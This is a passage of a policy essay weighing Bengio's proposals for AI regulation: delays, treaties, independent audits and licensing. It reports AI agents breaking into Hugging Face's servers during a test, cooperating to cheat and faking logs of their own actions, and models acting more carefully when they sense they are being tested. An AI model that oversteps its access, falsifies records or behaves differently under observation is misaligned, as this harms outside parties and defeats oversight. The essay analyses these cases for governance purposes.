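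A ban would also stop developers from training models to reason. Altman pointed the Council to OpenAI's announcement that month that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Less ambitious research, such as training a robot arm by trial and error, could continue because Bengio's rule covered only highly advanced systems.

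Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, objected to any regulation of AI research. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that it was counterproductive, and that debating existential risk was premature until researchers could design a system that learned as well as a cat. His point about timing is much weaker now that AI agents have broken into another company's servers, but the objection to regulating research, as opposed to products, does not depend on how capable the systems are. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that precaution leaves people with fewer and worse products, and that governments should write targeted rules for problems as they appear.

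Targeted rules work well when the first accident is small enough to learn from. Bengio told the senators that governments should not wait for a "black swan", a rare event with enormous consequences, and cited the COVID pandemic as an example of how fast events can overtake preparation. So he and his critics disagree less about the value of AI than about whether people will still be able to correct the first serious failure.

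Limits on action make agents less useful, since their usefulness comes largely from nobody having to approve each step. If the hospital's clerk must approve four hundred changes a day, the hospital saves little money, and the clerk will probably start approving them unread. Bengio noted this weakness in military systems, whose operators tend to follow a computer's recommendations even when it is fallible. A rule closer to the reasoning behind precaution would depend on whether an action can be undone. An agent could reorder a waiting list freely, because staff can restore the old order, but it would need a person's approval to destroy records or send money abroad.

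### What a delay is worth

By 2026 Bengio was also asking the companies to slow down. His October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), described the Council speeches by Altman and Dario Amodei as very similar to his own. He summarized them in three sentences, including "We need to slow down", which is his own wording. He also quoted Altman as saying "We have a choice in front of us", and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) confirms the quotation. Altman went on to contrast two possible futures, a renaissance of creativity and an industrial revolution full of upheaval, but Bengio used the line for the choice between continuing the race and leaving it.

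Elsewhere in the speech Altman did commit himself to slowing down when necessary, as OpenAI had done before. The question for him, as for Bengio, is when the time gained is worth its price. A delay pays when

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of disaster that the delay achieves, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of waiting.

Suppose that delaying a new kind of agent by a year would cost society $200 billion in lost benefits, and that a disaster would cost $50 trillion. If the delay cuts the probability of disaster from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, it saves 0.5 percent of $50 trillion, or $250 billion on average, and is worth it. If it cuts the probability only to 1.8 percent, it saves $100 billion and is not worth it. The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, so even if the risk were 20 percent, a delay that didn't lower it would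 waste $200 billion.

The loss is the hardest number to choose. Someone who counts all the future generations that a disaster might prevent could put it a thousand times higher, at $50 quadrillion. The one-year delay then pays if it cuts the risk by four in a million, a change too small for anyone to estimate. At the same cost per year, a delay of a century would pay if it cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points. If the loss has no upper limit, any delay that reduces the risk at all pays, however long it lasts. A one-day pause and a thousand-year ban both come out infinitely valuable, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

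The philosopher Neil Manson compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Pascal argued that an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God, even if God is very unlikely to exist. The standard objection is that the argument works equally well for any other god who promises the same reward. Similarly, advanced AI might help people stop an engineered pandemic. If the loss from that pandemic is also infinite, delaying AI has both infinite expected benefit and infinite expected harm, which is a numerical version of Sunstein's objection. If the losses are finite, the two risks can be weighed against each other. If the one-year delay cuts the risk of an AI disaster by 0.5 percentage points but raises the risk of an equally bad pandemic by 0.2 points, the net saving is $150 billion, which is less than the delay costs.

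Irreversibility gives Bengio a better argument than an infinite loss does. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that people can control the new agents, which would then bring $10 trillion in benefits, and a 10 percent chance that they cannot, which would cost $50 trillion and could never be undone. Releasing the agents now is worth $4 trillion on average. Suppose also that a year of research, costing $200 billion, would reveal which case is true. People could then release the agents only if they were controllable, which raises the average to $8.8 trillion. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing the agents now has a positive expected value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the same point in 1974 about building on wild land, which nobody can restore afterward.

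If the year of research revealed nothing, waiting would be worth $3.8 trillion, less than releasing the agents at once. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people do during it. Bengio seems to agree. "Society needs time", he told AFP, meaning time to build institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). A delay that also stopped researchers from studying advanced systems would teach them less, so the strictest pause may not be the most useful.

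### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

The calculation assumes that the danger will not arrive while people prepare. If one company pauses and a rival builds the same system, the pause may not reduce the risk, and may raise it if the rival is more careless. Bengio reported two versions of this argument in his letter. Americans say that China must not be first to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Each American company also says that it must beat the others, because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects both because he thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

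He told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because each company may still be right to think that stopping alone would achieve little. His remark that everyone loses this race is a better answer.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to develop AI or hold back. If AI always does what its owner wants, a country gets 3 points when both hold back, 5 when it races alone, 0 when only its rival races and 1 when both race. Now suppose that AI may escape control, and that each country that races adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 30 points. Each country that races then lowers both countries' scores by 3 points on average.

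| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| AI always obeys: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| AI always obeys: race | 5 | 1 |
| AI may escape control: hold back | 3 | −3 |
| AI may escape control: race | 2 | −5 |

Whatever its rival does, a country does better to race if AI always obeys and to hold back if AI may escape. In the second case, neither country needs a treaty. But racing becomes the better choice again if each racer adds only a 3 percent chance of disaster. Governments act on their own estimates of that chance, which differ enormously, and those who think the danger is small have good reason to race. President Donald Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called such fears overblown, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

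Bengio's reply on the race depends heavily on his view of how AI systems pursue goals. If AI systems reliably obey, a country that wins the race gets what it wanted, and the loser has good reason to fear the winner. Both countries would still face some danger, since terrorists could use a stolen model against either. But a government might expect to manage that danger with better security at home, without giving up its lead.

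Companies have also promised restraint on their own. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each technology it released was safe. But ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within about a week of their leaders' first calls to "pace the frontier". Amodei also said that managing the risks was a global problem bigger than any one company.

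### A treaty and a UN agency

Bengio has wanted an international agreement since 2023. He asked the senators to support a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would standardize rules on access, cybersecurity, safety and fairness, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point. National regulators would enforce a global minimum, and countries would use trade barriers to press others to comply. These barriers would give the treaty some force against countries that refuse to sign, because companies based there would still have to meet the standard to sell in countries that signed.

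In his letter, Bengio recalled a similar attempt in 1946, when Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, offered at the UN to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because, as Bengio put it, neither side would leave the race first. Washington wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while Moscow wanted the bombs banned first. An AI treaty would face the same dispute over who goes first, and it would be harder to police because a model's parameters, unlike uranium, can be copied onto a disk.

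The companies have moved toward supporting a global body but have not settled on its form. Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026) reported that Altman proposed one similar to the atomic energy agency at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By July he wanted a forum led by the United States that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Sharing the technology would give other countries a reason to join, but China would find American leadership hard to accept. Bengio's agency would instead belong to the UN.

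The Security Council meeting on September 23 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told members that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new structures of global governance (KSL, *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*). The day before, Trump had called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme". Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration was isolated in this view, and that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position.

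The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for all humanity, The News International reported. China also wanted regulation of technology companies and more cooperation on open-source technology. At another Council debate on November 24, Fu asked countries to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology, and told them not to stretch the concept of national security or put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China would therefore probably welcome Bengio's UN agency but resist the trade barriers that he would use to enforce its rules. Neither China nor the United States joined the more than 20 mostly European leaders who called for binding safety measures before the September meeting.

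Shang and Tan (2026) write in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, that Russia's delegate agreed humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Britain was more favorable, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards.

Smaller countries have become much more interested. In 2026, 135 leaders raised AI during the UN General Assembly's main week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. At its close he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight,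 according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Guterres agrees with Bengio on independent evaluation and incident reporting, but he left open whether developers would need permission.

Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded a call for such control from the leaders of Finland and Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But in its own statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every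 country a basic level of computing power.

These aims could fit together in a single treaty. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear power, and an AI treaty could offer computing power to countries that accept limits on frontier systems. That would give many governments a reason to sign, but it would offer little to the United States or China, which already have the computing power and would have to accept most of the limits.

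## What would a mandatory risk assessment examine, and who would carry it out?

Bengio uses "risk assessment" to mean a documented examination of the harm an AI system could cause. He told the senators in 2023 that developers should make one before training, before deployment and afterward. In his 2026 speech to the Security Council, he said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it, so a developer could fail either assessment. Neither text lists what the experts should check, but much of it follows from what exists at each stage: a plan before training, a finished model before release, and a record of the model's behavior once people use it.

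### The three stages

Before training, the developer can document how much computing power and data it will use, which tasks it will reward, what software tools the agents will practice with, and how it will isolate them from the outside world. The experts can also test the developer's earlier models to estimate what the new one will be able to do. Suppose the last three models solved 5, 15 and 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, each after three times as much training as the one before. The next will probably solve well over half, so the experts might insist on stronger containment before training begins.

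Projections like this are often wrong, so an approval could cover training only up to a certain point, where the developer would pause and the experts would test the partly trained model. If the experts rejected the plan, the developer would have to change it or cancel the run. Rejection costs least at this stage because most of the money is still unspent.

Before release, experts can test what the model is able to do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. A model can be safe in one of these respects and not in another. To test the tendencies of the hospital agent that shortens waiting lists, an examiner could give it a list that can't be shortened honestly, include some referrals that no doctor seems to be checking, and watch whether the agent tampers with them. To test its safeguards, the examiner could pose as a corrupt contractor and order the agent to drop certain patients.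 A dangerous ability need not block release if the safeguards are strong, and a regulator could approve a narrower use, such as an agent that only suggests schedules. But the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars by then, and will press hard for approval.

Once people use the system, the evidence comes from logs, complaints and accidents. Customers also connect the agent to new software and the developer keeps updating it, so an old approval gradually stops matching the system in use. Without the common definition of AI incidents that Bengio asked the Council for, the company with the narrowest definition would report the fewest incidents. The developer can restrict or withdraw a system that fails at this stage, unless it is an open-weight model, which would therefore need a much stricter examination before release.

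The records themselves need protection. Germer (2026), an accountant, argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and someone truly independent verifies the records. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face experimented with faking the record of their own actions, which strengthens the argument.

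### Harm inside the company

An AI agent can act before its developer sells it to anyone, because reinforcement learning often requires it to practice with software tools. If Bengio is right that agents acquire unintended aims during this process, the danger begins in training. By contrast, a drug regulator can concentrate on what happens when people take a new drug, because the drug can't hurt anyone while it sits in a laboratory.

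The attack on Hugging Face supports Bengio's view of when risk assessments should take place. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, and nearly all of them ran on a model that the company had not meant to release, so a pre-release assessment would not have covered it.

An examination before training might also have missed the problem, because the experts would have had to predict from a plan that agents would find a way to communicate and cooperate in cheating. They would have had a better chance of finding it between training and the first large internal use, when there was a model to test. In a letter of September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the US Senate for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Bengio's "safe to deploy" could include internal use, though his speech did not say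 so.

The case for examining AI systems inside the company is weaker if they never acquire goals of their own, but some risks remain. A thief could steal the model's parameters, an employee could misuse it, and an agent could damage other people's computers after misreading an instruction. These are good reasons to check a company's security and to test a model before thousands of copies start work. They are much weaker reasons to ask whether training itself is safe, since an obedient model does little harm until someone gives it a harmful or careless instruction. The question of whether a model is safe to train therefore depends more than the rest of the assessment on Bengio's view of whether AI systems will pursue their own goals.

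### Who chooses the auditor?

Bengio told the Security Council that the world needs "true scientific independence from the companies". A developer that chooses its own assessor would have trouble meeting that standard. On November 9 he took part in President Emmanuel Macron's meeting on AI and security in Paris. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), the guests included the leaders of eight countries, the US Treasury secretary and the heads of seven AI companies, among them Altman and Amodei.

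Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a "Paris Call" promising ways to shut systems down. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

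More than 100 experts, including Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organized the letter. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, reported that the evaluators would review the systems, any real-world harm, and how companies train, deploy and oversee their models. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who once led a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, signed the letter. He said companies should not be "grading their own homework" and that evaluators need deep access and protection from retaliation.

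Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit outside evaluators. Amodei proposed on September 12 that evaluators work inside the companies, with a right to publish and access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, asked two people about this proposal, and neither liked it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expected auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, thought the company would decide what to redact for commercial and political reasons.

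Their objections conflict slightly. Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are as useless to them as none. An auditor who keeps a distance from the staff will probably understand less. Rotating the auditors, or having a separate team write the final judgment, might preserve some distance and some understanding, but neither would change who pays the auditor.

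Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is mainly concerned with who pays for the assessment. Many American proposals rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet its safety goals. In most of these proposals, the developer chooses and pays the organization. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares this arrangement with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could shop for the agency most likely to rate their securities well, so the agencies competed by being lenient. Supporters of private verification expect competition to raise standards, but Weil thinks it would lower them.

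The government could revoke the license of any private verifier that was too lenient. Weil replies that this would require public officials who can second-guess difficult technical judgments and resist powerful companies. If the government had such officials, it would have much less reason to hire private verifiers.

Defenders of the model often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier that is paid by manufacturers and whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil answers that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might electrocute, so they want an honest mark, and manufacturers have to care about it. But a company that buys an AI agent may be in no danger if the agent attacks somebody else. He would replace the auditors with insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk.

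Experimental evidence suggests that the choice of auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had someone else recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

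A government could copy most of this for frontier AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Rechecking their findings would be the hard part, because it is less clear-cut than having a second inspector measure the same chimney. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model's odd behavior shows a dangerous tendency or a badly written test.

### The rules that exist

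No American rule yet requires a developer to prove to outside experts that a system is safe before training it. The main rules, whether enacted, proposed or agreed, require much less.

| Rule | Status | Who examines the developer | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company assesses itself, and the state can check its claims | Required outside audits; approval before training or release |
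| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | An independent auditor, every year | An audit before each new model is trained |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Licensed private organizations | Auditors that the developer does not choose |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | An outside auditor that each company hires | Qualifications for auditors; a date for finishing; penalties |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as a way to avoid both the risk of locking in bad rules by acting too early and the risk of leaving people exposed by waiting. The law lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which should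 help lawmakers write better rules later. The report argues that California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents.

Companies must report serious incidents within 15 days, but no government body has the power to act on the reports, according to The Progressive's opinion piece *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026). The piece argues that Congress should act before a crisis to give the government legal authority to shut down a dangerous system. Under Bengio's scheme, the government would intervene earlier, by withholding approval.

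Other states have gone further on audits. Besides annual audits, Illinois requires reports before companies deploy new or modified frontier models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone outside it from selling audits. Its companion, SB 813, asks a state agency to gather working groups that would set standards for verification organizations. Weil wrote in July that SB 813 had failed; that version would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Connecticut will pilot a milder incentive, in which certification helps a company in court but does not fully protect it.

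The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on July 23, 2026, would set national rules for advanced AI. It grew out of a June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which already had a part on independent verification. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and its duties would increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, which the bill lacked.

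On September 15, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, its first support for a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two days later, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill's sponsors want to replace differing state rules, but ARI and its allies asked the Senate to let states keep stricter ones and to let the government, rather than AI companies, set the safety standards.

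Since June the White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order that month let the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, Newsday (2026) reported. In an accord on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026. By January 31 they are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no binding deadline for the auditors to finish.

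The accord also does not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) noted in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then certify them. It could also agree to examine only the controls likely to pass, and customers might take the favorable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gaps are real. Two companies could both comply with the accord even if one had a thorough audit and the other had almost none.

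### Can testing show that a system is safe?

Even a fully independent auditor can't rule out rare misbehavior by testing a sample of tasks. If a model would misbehave in a fraction *p* of tasks, it has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* independent tests without misbehaving. After *n* clean tests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 clean tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000, so a model given a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave about 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to once a day would take 3 million clean tests.

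This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied whom they appeared to be working for. Krywko reported that the differences were small on average, but that the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Since those employees run many of the tests, a model may look slightly safer in testing than in ordinary use.

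If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 95 percent of them, only 500 of the 10,000 tests reveal anything. The auditor can then rule out only misbehavior rates above 0.6 percent, or 6,000 tasks a day. To calculate this, the auditor has to know how often the model recognizes a test. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they knew who was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, and that researchers do not know how to solve the problem.

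None of this proves that models set out to deceive their examiners. A model trained on human writing might be more careful with experts because people are. But Bengio's account predicts a worse problem, because an agent rewarded whenever a monitor misses its violations has a reason to learn when it is being monitored. If he is right, assessments are least reliable for the systems that most need them. Otherwise, misleading test results are more likely to be accidental, and auditors can reduce them by making the tests more realistic.

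Auditors disagree about how to respond. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that checking random conversations does not help anticipate new problems. Both are probably right. Sampling estimates how often a known kind of failure happens in ordinary use, but a catastrophe might come from a kind that has never occurred. An examination would need both realistic samples and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

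Regulators in other dangerous industries ask for an argument as well as test results. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring a "safety case" for each offshore installation, in which the operator explains why its risks are under control and gives the evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. They also considered relying on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

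Some of these arguments are easier to support than others. An auditor can check inability by having experts try hard to make the model do something dangerous. If they fail after months with the right tools and extra training, the result is fairly convincing, though a better method might still succeed. This argument is ceasing to hold for frontier agents, at least for hacking. To check the controls, a team of experts can act as a hostile model and look for ways around them, without needing to know the real model's goals. Trustworthiness is the hardest to establish, because a well-disguised bad system would show the same good behavior.

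Experts can sometimes show that a particular system, with particular tools and controls, is very unlikely to cause a particular harm, but they cannot show that a capable, widely used agent is safe in general. Bengio's demand is workable for narrow uses today if regulators ask only for the first kind of evidence, but no frontier agent could pass if they require proof of general safety. Bengio may not regard that as a defect, because he wants developers to replace today's agents with AI that is safe by design.

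There may also be too few people to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role. METR and Redwood's three investigators had to use one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to read most of the transcripts. Auditors on a yearly cycle would also struggle to keep up with companies that release several models a year.

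### The costs to small developers and research

An assessment has a large fixed cost, because examiners have to do much of the same work for a small developer as for a large one. A $5 million assessment would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50 percent to that of a $10 million run. A university laboratory could not pay for one. Desai, whose firm would profit from more audits, warned that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. It could also strengthen the largest companies by limiting competition to those that could afford approval.

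The usual answer to concerns about cost is a threshold that spares smaller developers or less risky models. The FRONTIER Act would concentrate on the largest developers, and Franklin said that it targets only a "handful of companies". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted light treatment for small, predictable models and academic research. A threshold solves most of the cost problem, but company size is a rough guide to danger. A small team that finds a much better algorithm might escape the rules, while a rich company might have to pay to assess a harmless model. A rule based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but someone would have to run initial tests on each model to decide whether it needed a full assessment.

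An examination before training also requires a company to disclose a method that its rivals may not know about, before the company has gained anything from it. Academic researchers publish their methods, but may not want a reviewer who works on similar problems to see an unfinished idea. Publishing the auditor's findings can show attackers where a system is weak. Drug regulators manage a similar problem by examining confidential manufacturing details without publishing them. AI auditors could do the same, as long as they still published what they had tested, what they had left out and whether the system passed.

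Delays in approval might hurt researchers most. A laboratory may run hundreds of small experiments to find out why models cheat, and requiring approval for each one would stop most of that work. Regulators could instead approve a program of experiments within set limits, much as an ethics board approves a medical trial without reviewing every dose.

Using public evaluators would address several of these objections. A government institute could test small developers' models for free, and a developer could not replace it with a more lenient evaluator. But public bodies can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees handle much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff to do the work itself. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public AI evaluator would have to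 compete for specialists with companies that can pay them far more.

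## How would registration and licensing work, and what would they cost open research?

An assessment can stop a dangerous system only if someone has the power to refuse permission. In Bengio's program, a regulator would do this by withholding or revoking a license. Registration only requires a developer to tell the state that a model exists or is in training, after which the developer can proceed without approval. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe registration as close to checking a box, whereas licensing requires officials to review each applicant in advance. Registration can also amount to licensing in practice. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it accepts them.

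### The 2023 design

Bengio asked the senators for both registration and licensing. Developers would register an advanced model if they trained it with more than a set amount of compute. Companies and people with access to "highly capable" systems would need a license, and only license holders could have the source code and trained parameters of models above a "critical threshold of competency". He gave no figure for either threshold. Registration would depend on compute, which a developer can calculate in advance, while licensing would depend on a judgment about what the model can do.

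He also did not say whether typing questions into a chatbot counts as "access". It presumably does not, because he separately wanted automated screening of users' requests, which would matter much less if regulators had already vetted every user. On this reading, the public could keep using AI as a supervised service, and licenses would cover the people who can change or copy a model.

Registration helps officials enforce other rules. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a shipping company each report that an AI agent altered records. Without a registry, officials may not notice that all three agents run on the same model. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But they also give the example of clinical trials, whose sponsors must post results in a federal database. Almost 55 percent of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules,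 and officials avoided imposing fines, which could cost a sponsor thousands of dollars for each day of delay.

The European Union already has something like the registration half of the design. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check developers' compute figures.

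No Western government yet requires a license to train a frontier model. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing expressly ruled out interpreting it to authorize mandatory licensing, according to a Hoover Institution paper, and he had already withdrawn a more ambitious draft. China comes closest. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment, largely about content, and file with the internet regulator.

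### How medicine, aviation and nuclear energy decide

In 2026, Bengio's models for licensing were medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. All three license people as well as things, as his 2023 design did, but their methods for deciding what is safe differ considerably.

| Field | What needs permission | How the authority decides | What frontier AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Each drug, for a stated use; doctors | Trials on patients compare benefits with harms | One stated use, and a product that stays the same |
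| Aviation | Each aircraft design; each plane; pilots | Engineers calculate how often combinations of parts will fail | Parts whose failure rates anyone can measure separately |
| Nuclear energy | Each reactor on its site; operators | The company shows that the plant would survive a list of possible accidents | An agreed list of accidents |

Nuclear licensing most closely matches the procedure Bengio wants. Under the traditional American system, a utility needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it, much as he wants developers to show that a system is safe to train and then that it is safe to deploy. An AI regulator could limit delays at the first step with a deadline like the one in drug law, where a company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plan and may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. But a developer that began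 training only because officials missed the deadline would not have shown that its system was safe to train.

Aviation has the strictest standard and the one that AI is furthest from meeting. American rules require catastrophic failures to be so improbable that engineers usually aim for less than one in a billion hours of flight. Flying a new plane for that long is impractical, so engineers measure how often each pump and sensor fails, install duplicates, and calculate the chance that all of them fail together. A neural network doesn't divide into parts whose failure rates can be measured separately, so an examiner can only test the whole system, which cannot rule out rare failures.

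Medicine shows that licensing AI is possible when the use is narrow. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, the first of them in 1995. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans has one job, and doctors can check its answers. The agency has also begun to let makers agree in advance on a plan for updates, so that small changes don't need new approval. But Guha and colleagues point out that standards work best when they copy the conditions of actual use, and developers do not build a general-purpose model for any particular use. A regulator could still license AI one use at a time, which would handle most ordinary harms. But this would miss Bengio's main worry, that a model can acquire bad goals in training, before anybody has chosen a use for it.

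Licensing in these fields is also slow and expensive. The median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers suspect that the agency saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. Another study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. In nuclear energy, only three new commercial reactors started up in the United States between 1997 and 2024, though cheap gas and construction overruns were a large part of the reason.

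### Does licensing follow from access?

Bengio based his case for licensing on access, one of his four conditions for major harm. Suppose a million people download a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and one in 100,000 of them would try. That makes ten people. If only 5,000 licensed employees can access the parameters, the expected number falls to 0.05, and background checks should reduce it further. This argument does not depend on AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

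Licensing works less well against loss of control. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face, and it is hard to imagine a licensing board turning OpenAI away. Restricting access keeps malicious and careless people from a system, but the attack required no malicious people. In such cases a license helps mainly through its conditions, such as an approved plan for containing agents, and through the company's fear of losing it. Bengio seems to have had this in mind in 2026, when he told the Council that licensing would "incentivize safe development".

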